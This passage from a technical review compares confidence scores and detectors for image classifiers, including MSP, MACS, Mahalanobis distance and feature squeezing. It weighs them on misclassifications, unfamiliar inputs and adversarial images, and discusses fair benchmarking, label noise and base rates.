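Here the MSP fails on noise instead of BIM. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that it detected noise well, with AUROCs of 90% and 99%, for a network that also read MNIST digits. The score and the familiar pictures are the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the networks or from how the researchers generated the noise. A good result on noise for one network does not guarantee that the MSP will reject noise for another.

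The Trust Score's results on Gaussian noise show that a score can do much better on AUROC than on FPR95. Its AUROC is 82.2%, but its FPR95 is 100%, meaning that every noise picture passed a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified digits. This could happen if the noise pictures all have similar scores, higher than those of the lowest-scoring 5% of digits but lower than those of most others. That would fit the Trust Score's tendency to approach 1 far from the training data.

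Aigrain and Detyniecki also found that the largest logit averaged 16.5 on correctly classified digits, 10.8 on BIM pictures, 8.8 on FGSM pictures and 3.4 on DeepFool pictures. The lower values on attacked pictures are surprising, since an attack could raise the logit of the wrong class. They suggest that lowering the other logits is easier and also raises the softmax value.

The finding makes logit scores look more promising for detecting attacks, at least for this network. Aigrain and Detyniecki did not report the maximum logit as a separate detector, but they gave its spread for each group. If the values are normally distributed, the maximum logit would have an AUROC of about 79% on BIM and 91% on FGSM. That is slightly better than the MSP's 76.0% and 85.6% but well below Introspection-Net's results. The pattern of the other logits must therefore also help, along with the training on attacked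 images.

### Earlier detectors for more than one task

Several groups had already looked for one score that could detect more than one kind of problem. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) addressed the vulnerability of image classifiers to ordinary distortions, such as noise, and to small changes made by an attacker. It proposed replacing the softmax with a confidence score based on density.

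The Deep Mahalanobis Detector (DMD) followed in 2018. Its basic version slightly changes the picture's pixels, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the features just before the logits. The full version repeats this at several layers and combines the distances with a logistic regression, which needs examples of unfamiliar or attacked pictures. Its designers intended it to detect both unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples, and reported that it beat softmax scores by a wide margin on both.

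Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, also from 2018, finds a picture's nearest training pictures at each layer and checks whether their labels support the prediction. If a picture is classified as a cat but its neighbours are mostly dogs in the early layers and cats only in the last one, the prediction has little support. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019), a post on the cleverhans blog, describes several possible uses for the method. Neighbours from several classes suggest an ambiguous picture, and high uncertainty is a reason to withhold the prediction, whether the picture is unfamiliar or an attacker has manipulated it.

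cleverhans attributes the ambiguity to limited training data and describes it as epistemic uncertainty. That is only partly right, because a picture that is ambiguous in itself would have neighbours from several classes however large the training set was. A low score from this method also leaves open which problem has occurred.

Attribution-based confidence, a method from 2019, measures how the network responds to changes in a picture's features. A picture has too many features to try every combination, so the method concentrates on those that contribute most to the prediction. According to one peer reviewer (NeurIPS, 2019), its designers tested it on unfamiliar inputs, adversarial examples and adversarial patches, which an attacker can add to the image file or print out and place in the scene.

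### How MACS works

Capelli and colleagues combine ideas from these detectors in a method called Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS). It works on a finished network and needs no examples of attacks or unfamiliar inputs. For each new picture, MACS takes these steps:

1. At each chosen layer, compress the layer's input to a short list of numbers. A singular value decomposition of the layer's weights finds the directions to which the layer responds most strongly, and the method keeps only those.
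2. Compare the compressed input with clusters of training pictures, and compute a membership $m_i$ for each cluster $i$. The memberships sum to one.
3. Turn the memberships into probabilities for the classes. If $U_{l,i}$ is the share of class $l$ among the training pictures in cluster $i$, the probability of class $l$ at this layer is

$$g_l = \sum_i U_{l,i}\, m_i$$

4. Put the probabilities from all the layers side by side in a grid $G$, with one row per class and one column per layer. Compare $G$ with the typical grid $P$ of the predicted class, which comes from training pictures that the network classified correctly and confidently:

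$$s = \frac{\sum_{l,j} P_{l,j}\, G_{l,j}}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$$

The score $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two grids. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and lower if they differ.

For step 3, suppose a picture belongs 80% to a cluster in which nine of ten training pictures are cats, and 20% to another in which two of ten are. The probability of "cat" at that layer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

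The next invented example shows step 4 for a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and three layers. The network predicts "cat" for both pictures:

| Layer | Typical p(cat) | Ordinary cat | Attacked dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| **Score** | | 0.99 | 0.77 |

At the last layer, the attacked dog image looks more like a cat than the real cat image does, so a score computed only from that layer would be higher for the attacked image. MACS gives the attacked image a lower score because its activations in the earlier layers still resemble those of a dog. An attacker who knew about the method could try to change those activations too, but Capelli and colleagues did not test this.

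### MACS and its competitors

The experiments use two networks that Capelli and colleagues adapted to CIFAR-100. VGG16, an older convolutional network, is 77.0% accurate, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is 86.6% accurate. The unfamiliar pictures are scenes from Places365 and house numbers from SVHN. The adversarial examples come from BIM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool, and again only successful attacks count.

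Besides the MSP, the competing methods include DOCTOR and Relative Uncertainty (Rel-U). Rel-U also uses the softmax values, but it learns which combinations of classes signal an error from correct and incorrect predictions on held-out pictures. Feature squeezing, a detector of adversarial examples, compares the network's output for a picture with its outputs for filtered versions of it, such as one with fewer brightness levels and one with noise removed. A large difference suggests that the picture is adversarial.

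The table gives AUROCs in percent, with VGG16 first and the transformer second. It includes only the basic version of DMD, because the full version has to train on examples of unfamiliar or attacked pictures.

| Score | Errors | Places365 | SVHN | BIM | PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 83 / 87 | 85 / 88 | 81 / 90 | 78 / 85 | 79 / 87 | 90 / 95 | 93 / 95 |
| MSP | 87 / 90 | 84 / 84 | 82 / 90 | 51 / 56 | 50 / 55 | 96 / 95 | 96 / 93 |
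| DOCTOR | 87 / 90 | 84 / 85 | 82 / 91 | 52 / 56 | 50 / 55 | 94 / 93 | 96 / 92 |
| Rel-U | 85 / 82 | 74 / 67 | 64 / 67 | 47 / 48 | 47 / 50 | 90 / 80 | 86 / 73 |
| Feature squeezing | 85 / 86 | 80 / 86 | 86 / 94 | 89 / 83 | 91 / 81 | 97 / 97 | 89 / 91 |
| DMD, basic | 46 / 72 | 69 / 97 | 45 / 90 | 42 / 75 | 56 / 80 | 47 / 74 | 57 / 87 |

MACS clearly beats the MSP on BIM and PGD, the two attacks that produce confident wrong predictions, but has no consistent advantage elsewhere. On ordinary errors, the MSP has the higher AUROC for both networks, although Capelli and colleagues say in their abstract that MACS surpasses the best existing methods. They acknowledge the MSP's better result in the body of the paper and conclude that the network's own output is a very good estimator of whether its prediction is right.

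MACS has the lowest FPR95 on errors, 63% against the MSP's 65% on VGG16 and 55% against 57% on the transformer. These differences may be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 1 point for VGG16 and 1.4 points for the transformer. VGG16 makes about 2,300 errors on the 10,000 test pictures, and the transformer makes about 1,340.

A user cannot know in advance which kind of problem the next picture will have, so Capelli and colleagues also tested each score with one fixed threshold, which accepts 95% of correctly classified pictures. They then measured the share of bad pictures that passed, for ordinary errors, five strengths of corruption, two unfamiliar datasets and four attacks:

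| Score | VGG16, average | VGG16, worst case | Transformer, average | Transformer, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 60% | 79% | 53% | 81% |
| MSP | 63% | 85% | 60% | 84% |
| DOCTOR | 63% | 84% | 62% | 84% |
| Feature squeezing | 60% | 84% | 57% | 88% |

MACS does best in this test, though more than half of the bad pictures still pass. The average also depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets. Five of the twelve figures are for corrupted pictures, which count as bad even when the network classifies them correctly, as it probably does for many of the mildly corrupted ones. If the corruptions are left out and errors, unfamiliar inputs and attacks get equal weight, MACS keeps its advantage on the transformer but loses almost all of it on VGG16. The averages on VGG16 are then about 56% for MACS, 56% for feature squeezing and 58% for the MSP, and on the transformer they are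 44%, 49% and 50%.

MACS adds about 2.8 times the network's own running time on VGG16 and 0.95 times on the transformer. Feature squeezing adds about 290 times on VGG16 and 180 times on the transformer, while DOCTOR adds practically nothing. MACS is therefore fast for a method that also detects confident attacks. For ordinary errors, DOCTOR or the MSP does at least as well in AUROC while adding almost no running time.

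### Had anyone tried these detectors on ordinary errors?

Capelli and colleagues justify their comparison partly by saying that techniques for detecting unfamiliar inputs or attacks "have never been explored for confidence estimation", by which they mean predicting whether ordinary test pictures are correctly classified. This is wrong for at least two important scores. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues tested both the maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance on ordinary test pictures from six datasets. Their results for a vision transformer are below, as AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

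| Dataset | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals) | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| BREEDS (groups of ImageNet classes) | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.02 | 4.91 | 5.21 |

On CIFAR-10, the sixth dataset, Mahalanobis distance was also worse than the MSP, at 1.48 against 0.95 (lower is better). Capelli and colleagues' finding that DMD predicts ordinary errors badly therefore confirmed a known weakness of Mahalanobis distance. The claim is more plausible for feature squeezing, which Jaeger and colleagues did not include. Feature squeezing predicted errors fairly well, with AUROCs only 2 and 4 points below the MSP's.

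### Whether rankings carry over

The results from MACS and its competitors also make it possible to check whether the best scores for ordinary errors are the best for other tasks. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same scores. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Comparing the six scores' order on errors with their order on each other task gives:

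| Other task | VGG16 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| C&W | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| SVHN | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Places365 | 0.39 | −0.35 |
| BIM | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| PGD | −0.45 | −0.06 |

With only six scores, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely by chance, so none of these figures is strong evidence alone. The overall pattern makes sense, though. The scores' ranking on misclassifications is closest to their ranking on DeepFool and C&W, whose images lie just past a decision boundary, as many ordinary misclassifications do. The rankings differ most for PGD on VGG16 and for Places365 on the transformer, where DMD is the best of the six scores despite being the worst at detecting misclassifications.

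The ranking of the scores can also change between networks on the same task. On Places365, DMD has the lowest AUROC of the six scores with VGG16 and the highest with the transformer.

Jaeger and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether rankings carry over from errors to unfamiliar inputs. They trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures, new varieties of known classes, and unseen classes. In every case they used AURC, which also depends on the classifier's accuracy. When testing unseen classes, they removed the familiar pictures that the classifier got wrong, so that a score gains nothing by accepting them. This is how three scores performed with the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, again with AURC multiplied by 1,000:

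| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted pictures | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Unseen classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The MSP is best on the first three tests and Mahalanobis distance is best on the fourth. Every score has a high AURC on unseen classes because each picture from those classes counts as an error. Assuming the fourth test uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, even a perfect score would have an AURC of about 169, because accepting every picture means accepting more errors than correct predictions. The MSP is 69 points above this minimum and Mahalanobis distance is 50 above, so the choice of score matters more than it appears from the raw figures.

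Across the whole study, the MSP or its average over dropout passes was best or nearly best on all the ordinary test sets and on all changes except unseen classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beats this baseline over a realistic range of failures. They also say that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs have an advantage mainly on classes very different from the known ones, with Mahalanobis distance on SVHN as the only exception. But the fourth row of the table is another exception, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar kinds of pictures and Mahalanobis distance is still ahead of both logit-based scores. This does not affect their general conclusion about the MSP.

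Even when the task remains misclassification detection, new pictures can reorder the scores. CAMELYON contains tissue samples, and its shifted test set comes from a hospital that was absent from training. Jaeger and colleagues obtained these AURCs, multiplied by 1,000:

| Network and score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MSP | 10.1 | 143 |
| Convolutional network, ConfidNet | 5.04 | 132 |
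| Convolutional network, Deep Gamblers | 4.08 | 218 |
| Transformer, MSP | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| Transformer, MSP averaged over dropout passes | 0.05 | 304 |

ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the network to abstain on difficult images. Deep Gamblers has the lowest AURC on the familiar hospitals but does much worse than the MSP on the new one, whereas ConfidNet beats the MSP on both. Averaging over dropout passes appears to improve the transformer on the familiar hospitals, but on the new one its AURC is almost five times that of the ordinary MSP. Some of these changes may come from lower accuracy rather than poorer ranking, because Deep Gamblers and dropout averaging both alter the predictions. The CAMELYON results also varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs for the convolutional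 network.

Theory about the two kinds of uncertainty did not reliably predict the rankings either. It implies that mutual information should be most useful on unfamiliar pictures, and expected entropy, the average entropy of the separate dropout passes, on ordinary ones. Expected entropy was generally better on ordinary pictures, but mutual information was not generally better on shifted ones. With house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, mutual information had the lower, and so better, AURC for the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 (535 against 544), but expected entropy did for the one trained on CIFAR-10 (429 against 453).

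*What classifiers know what they don't?* (2021) introduces UIMNET, a benchmark that combines eight training methods with up to six uncertainty measures, including the MSP, the gap between the two largest softmax values, entropy and a Gaussian density for each class. All the training methods use the same data splits, network designs and hyperparameter search. For unfamiliar pictures, the paper reports each measure's AUROC and its mistakes at a fixed threshold. For familiar pictures, it reports accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error, none of which shows whether a measure ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. These metrics can identify a good combination of training method and measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they cannot show whether the same combination detects errors well.

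Some evidence supports a weaker kind of transfer, in which errors on one task help to set the threshold for another. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) reports that misclassified familiar images can be used in place of unfamiliar ones to calibrate a detector. This would be useful because a developer always has some misclassified images but rarely knows what unfamiliar ones will arrive.

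Capelli and colleagues' figures for the MSP suggest that a threshold strict enough to reject most of a model's errors would also reject most of the unfamiliar pictures they tested, but would be too lenient for adversarial examples made with BIM and PGD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, 65% of VGG16's errors pass, compared with 57% of the house numbers and 50% of the Places365 scenes. For the transformer, the figures are 57%, 34% and 49%. The adversarial examples pass more often than the errors do, at 82% for BIM and 85% for PGD on VGG16, and 69% and 71% on the transformer.

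## What makes a comparison across tasks fair

A confidence score's rank can depend on how researchers set up the test. Their choice of classifier, tuning images, labels, cases that count as bad, and proportion of good to bad images can each favour some scores over others.

### One classifier for all the scores

Researchers can compute the MSP, the energy and the Trust Score from one trained network, so all three have to detect the same errors. Other methods, such as dropout averaging and Deep Gamblers, change the predictions and therefore the set of errors to detect. Such a method can look good by making more errors that are easy to detect.

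Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors and its confidence score detects them with an AUROC of 80%. A second method makes the same 100 errors with the same scores, plus 100 new ones that all score below every correct prediction. Its AUROC is about 90%, the average of 80% and 100%. But the user is worse off, because the second method has to withhold its predictions on 100 pictures that the first one classified correctly.

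Jaeger and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-100 with their convolutional network:

| Score | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| MSP averaged over dropout passes | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |
| MSP | 75.1% | 87.4% | 70.2 |
| Entropy | 73.3% | 87.4% | 77.0 |

ConfidNet has the best AUROC, but dropout averaging makes fewer classification errors and has the best AURC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC, which takes into account both how well confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions and how many errors the classifier makes.

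Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC for the same reason. They compared nine scores on six medical image datasets and wanted to measure the scores separately from the classifiers. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so it can have a lower risk-coverage curve even if it is no better at ranking its errors.

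AURC suits someone choosing a complete system, while AUROC suits someone choosing a score for a network they already have. If every score comes from the same network and doesn't change its predictions, differences in accuracy can't cause the two measures to disagree.

Even Jaeger and colleagues did not fully meet this condition. They fixed the network design but used validation data to decide whether to train with dropout for each score. On CIFAR-100, the MSP and entropy were therefore computed from different networks. The two scores have equal AUROCs, so the MSP's better AURC probably comes from its more accurate network.

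The main objection to requiring a shared classifier is that it excludes methods that change the training. For those methods, researchers can report accuracy, AUROC and AURC together. A single shared network may also happen to suit one score. In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mariani, Klomp and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, changing one part of the training at a time. MixUp, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, improved accuracy but made the MSP worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. A fair comparison therefore needs every score computed on each of several networks.

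### Tuning on the test anomalies

If a detector trains on the same kinds of anomaly that appear in the test, the result shows how well it recognises those kinds. It says little about new ones. The full version of the Deep Mahalanobis Detector, which has to train on examples of bad pictures, illustrates the difference. Capelli and colleagues trained it in two ways. In the "aware" setting, the examples came from the same dataset or attack as the test. In the "unaware" setting, they came from the other unfamiliar dataset or from the other three attacks. The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows:

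| Test | VGG16, aware | VGG16, unaware | Transformer, aware | Transformer, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 3 |
| SVHN | 88 | 82 | 95 | 51 |
| BIM | 78 | 70 | 86 | 83 |
| PGD | 92 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| C&W | 65 | 54 | 60 | 57 |
| DeepFool | 94 | 87 | 98 | 97 |

The 3% means that after learning from house numbers, the detector gave almost every unfamiliar scene a higher score than almost every familiar picture. The basic version, which learned from no anomalies, had an AUROC of 97% on the same test, so using house numbers as the example anomalies made the detector far worse.

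The reassuring unaware results for attacks came from a lenient test, in which the detector tested on PGD had been trained on examples that included BIM, a similar many-step attack. Neither setting covers attackers who know the detector.

Introspection-Net had an even greater advantage, since it trained on 700 examples of every kind of failure in its test. Aigrain and Detyniecki list the need for such examples as one of its main drawbacks. A fairer test would leave a whole group of failures out of training, for instance by training on errors, attacks and photographs and testing on noise. Leaving out only Gaussian noise would not be enough, since uniform noise would remain in the training set.

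Tuning can also be subtler, as with the Mahalanobis detector, where researchers usually use unfamiliar pictures to choose how strongly to change the pixels. Mariani and colleagues left out the pixel changes and gave every layer equal weight, so their version needs no unfamiliar pictures. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) still tuned, using six ImageNet classes, but tested on different data: six other ImageNet classes, digits, house numbers, textures, satellite images, food and products.

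There are two arguments against a strict ban on tuning. First, removing the tuned parts of a method may leave it weaker than the version its designers proposed. Second, some developers know which problems to expect and can tune for them. If a factory's camera fails mainly because of dust and glare, its engineers can collect examples of both, so the aware result is the relevant one for them. The unaware result is a better guide for other users.

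Researchers should also choose the threshold on familiar pictures, then check whether it still works on altered ones. Jaeger and colleagues used a method that picks a threshold on validation pictures so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted predictions is at most a chosen limit. They tried it with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and a limit of 15%. The error rate stayed within the limit on ordinary test pictures but exceeded it as the pictures became more corrupted. Choosing the threshold on the corrupted pictures would have hidden this problem.

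### Which pictures should a detector reject?

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs receives 100 drawings of known classes and gets 80 right. Whether a detector should reject those 80 depends on the purpose of the test:

| What counts as bad | Detector that rejects the 20 wrong predictions | Detector that rejects all 100 drawings |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong prediction | perfect | rejects 80 correct predictions |
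| A picture from an unfamiliar source | misses 80 drawings | perfect |
| A picture of an unfamiliar class | 20 false alarms | 100 false alarms |

A failure detector should keep the 80 correct predictions. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, the test should use those mistakes. They also point out that "outlier" is a subjective label when only the style has changed. There is no obvious point at which a blurred photograph becomes unfamiliar. They accept the label for problems without a classification task, such as finding anomalies in unlabelled data.

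Under the source-based definition of OOD, the detector should reject all 100 drawings. The argument for this is that accuracy on photographs is not evidence of accuracy on drawings, and we know the 80% figure only because someone had the correct labels. A hospital that has tested a classifier on one scanner may reasonably want to reject every image from a new scanner until someone has checked the results. The outlier label is also the same for every network, while the failure label depends on each network's predictions.

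The two goals also conflict over misclassified familiar pictures, because an ordinary OOD test penalises a detector for rejecting them. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the familiar pictures, the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar ones is

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

$A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for separating correctly classified familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for misclassified familiar pictures. Suppose a perfect failure detector gives every correct prediction a score of 1 and everything else 0. Its $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 100%, but its $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is only 50% because misclassified familiar pictures and unfamiliar ones all score 0. If the classifier is 75% accurate, the detector's AUROC in an OOD test is 87.5%.

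Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report the two parts separately and want both to be high. They describe existing detectors' poor separation of misclassified familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones as an important limitation. This would not matter to Jaeger and colleagues, for whom a system should withhold its prediction on both. The separation is useful when the two need different responses, such as retraining on known classes for misclassified pictures and adding a class for unfamiliar ones.

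OOD detectors may respond to style even when researchers want them to respond to class. Mariani and colleagues divided unfamiliar datasets into pictures that shared a class with CIFAR-10 and pictures that did not. Detectors that were better at flagging one group were usually better at flagging the other. The researchers conclude that detectors rely mostly on style, since the first group differs from CIFAR-10 only in style. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because better networks might be more sensitive to both style and class.

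The resizing experiment by Mariani and colleagues is stronger evidence. To compare Tiny ImageNet pictures with the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, researchers have to shrink them, and some methods of shrinking add visible noise. Mariani and colleagues resized the same pictures with different methods. The Mahalanobis detector did much better on the noisier versions, while the MSP improved less. A widely used set of resized pictures, released with ODIN, contains similar noise, so results on it may overstate how well feature-based detectors recognise unfamiliar classes.

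### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels penalise a confidence score for giving high confidence to correct predictions. Suppose 5,000 pictures pass a strict confidence threshold. The network misclassifies 10 of them and classifies another 50 correctly, but those 50 have wrong labels. The measured error rate is then 1.2% (60 errors) instead of 0.2% (10 errors).

The penalty is largest for the best scores. If a worse score lets through 40 true errors along with the same 50 wrong labels, its measured error rate is 1.8%. The better score lets through a quarter as many true errors, but its measured error rate is two thirds as high. A score that let through no true errors would still have a measured error rate of 1%.

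AUROC suffers as well. Take 10,000 test pictures with 500 true errors and a score that ranks every error below every correct prediction. If 100 of the correct predictions have wrong labels, and these are spread evenly over the scores, the measured AUROC is

$$\frac{500 \times 100\% + 100 \times 50\%}{600} \approx 92\%$$

Label errors lower AUROC more as classifiers become more accurate. If a classifier makes only 50 true errors, the same 100 wrong labels reduce the AUROC of a perfect confidence score to 67%.

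Random label errors affect every score, so the best one should still generally come first, although the differences between scores shrink and chance can reverse them. But people tend to mislabel difficult pictures, and a score that gives such pictures low confidence then gets credit for detecting errors that the network did not make.

Wrong labels can also hide errors. If the network makes its 10 mistakes on pictures whose labels contain the same mistakes, those predictions count as correct. The other 40 wrong labels then produce a measured error rate of 0.8%.

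Correcting the labels can introduce a new bias. If people recheck only the pictures on which one network confidently disagrees with the label, they remove many of that network's false errors but leave those of other networks. Rechecking every test picture, or a random sample, avoids this bias.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Most tests of OOD detectors use networks trained on carefully labelled data. To find out how much this matters, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers. The classifiers covered three network designs and 22 sets of training labels: four clean, six with real labelling mistakes and twelve with artificial ones. The test labels were always clean. The table gives some of the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 with human labelling mistakes, in percent. Each is a median over seven unfamiliar datasets.

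| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1 | 87.9 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 |
| DICE | 90.0 | 83.3 | 88.5 | 82.8 |

GRAM checks whether the features in several layers vary together as they normally do for a class. DICE computes the energy from only the strongest contributions to the logits.

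All four detectors do worse when even 9% of the training labels are wrong. Mahalanobis distance ranks above GRAM when the labels are clean but below it when 40% are wrong. However, Mahalanobis distance does better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%, which may reflect variation between training runs.

The effect also depends on the type of mistake. For CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 84.2% with clean labels. With about 26% of labels wrong, this fell to 74.4% for human mistakes and 80.4% for artificial ones that confused the same classes at the same rates. The human mistakes may be more harmful because they depend on the picture as well as the class. On Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites with 38% wrong labels, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 87.1% to 91.0%, while that of DICE fell from 85.0% to 75.7%.

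*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that simply adding an OOD detector to a network trained with a method that tolerates wrong labels is not enough. The paper's method corrects the training loss for label noise and separates data into a simple overall pattern and a few exceptions. The paper reports that this method clearly outperforms existing detectors, particularly when many labels are wrong.

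Clean training labels make sense for an experiment that studies only the score, but the detector that performs best there may not be best when the training data come from web searches or hurried annotators.

### Base rates

Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of normal ones, and 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged inputs, or 14%, are unfamiliar.

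In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of normal inputs that it rejects, the precision of its alarms is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $r$ at 80%, the precision varies as follows:

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Precision if 5% of normal inputs are rejected | Precision if 1% are rejected |
|---|---|---|
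| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% |

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the base rate. This helps when comparing scores, but the same AUROC can describe a useful detector for one task and a nearly useless one for another because their base rates differ. For example, ordinary errors might make up 5% of a system's inputs and attacks far less than 0.1%.

Average precision, which averages the precision over many thresholds, depends on the base rate. A random score has an average precision roughly equal to the share of cases it is meant to find. Aigrain and Detyniecki report this measure for tests with equal numbers of correct predictions and failures, so their values do not apply to a system where failures are rare. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that when errors are the cases to find, average precision is typically highest at the start of training,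 because the classifier is still making many errors.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. The 575 alarms are less than 6% of the inputs, and a person may be able to check them quickly. Some of the false alarms may also be for inputs that the classifier got wrong. If it was wrong about 200 of the 495 normal inputs that raised alarms, then 280 of the 575 alarms, or 49%, were for predictions that the system should have withheld. The base rate is often unknown and can change suddenly, for example when an attacker starts sending pictures, so researchers can report precision at several plausible base rates.

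### One score or several detectors

A confidence score alone is not enough to tell why a system flagged a picture. A score of 0.4 could come from a blurred cat, an animal the system has no class for or a photograph altered to fool it. Depending on the cause, the right response might be to ask a person to label the picture, add a class or investigate the sender. Separate detectors might help tell these cases apart, and each could use the method that works best for its task.

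Capelli and colleagues' results for VGG16 also suggest that separate detectors could catch more. The table gives the share of bad pictures that pass when each threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. The last column follows from the two before it, because the share of pictures that pass both thresholds cannot be larger than the share that pass the stricter one.

| Kind of picture | MACS | MSP | Feature squeezing | MSP and feature squeezing together |
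|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 63% | 65% | 76% | at most 65% |
| House numbers | 46% | 57% | 47% | at most 47% |
| Places365 | 44% | 50% | 67% | at most 50% |
| BIM | 77% | 82% | 28% | at most 28% |
| PGD | 73% | 85% | 32% | at most 32% |
| C&W | 50% | 30% | 16% | at most 16% |
| DeepFool | 36% | 19% | 67% | at most 19% |

The pair is far better than MACS on all four attacks, and at worst slightly behind it on the other three kinds of bad picture. But the comparison is not yet fair, because the pair may reject up to 10% of correct predictions, while MACS rejects 5%. Keeping the pair within 5% would require more lenient thresholds for both detectors, so more bad pictures would pass. Three independent detectors that each reject 5% of correct predictions would together reject about 14%.

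A detector's name also doesn't establish what is wrong with the inputs it flags. Feature squeezing was designed to detect attacks, but it also flags 24% of the ordinary pictures that VGG16 misclassifies. Suppose 10 BIM pictures arrive among 10,000 ordinary ones, of which VGG16 gets 2,300 wrong. Feature squeezing would flag about 7 of the attacked pictures, 552 of the misclassified ordinary ones and 385 of the correctly classified ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be for attacks.

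A compromise is to use one score to decide which predictions to withhold, and several detectors to examine only those. This limits the false alarms to those of the first score and makes slow detectors more practical. It does not work for confident attacks if the first score is the MSP, because most of the BIM pictures would pass without reaching the other detectors. It would also miss mislabelled pictures, which need a separate search.
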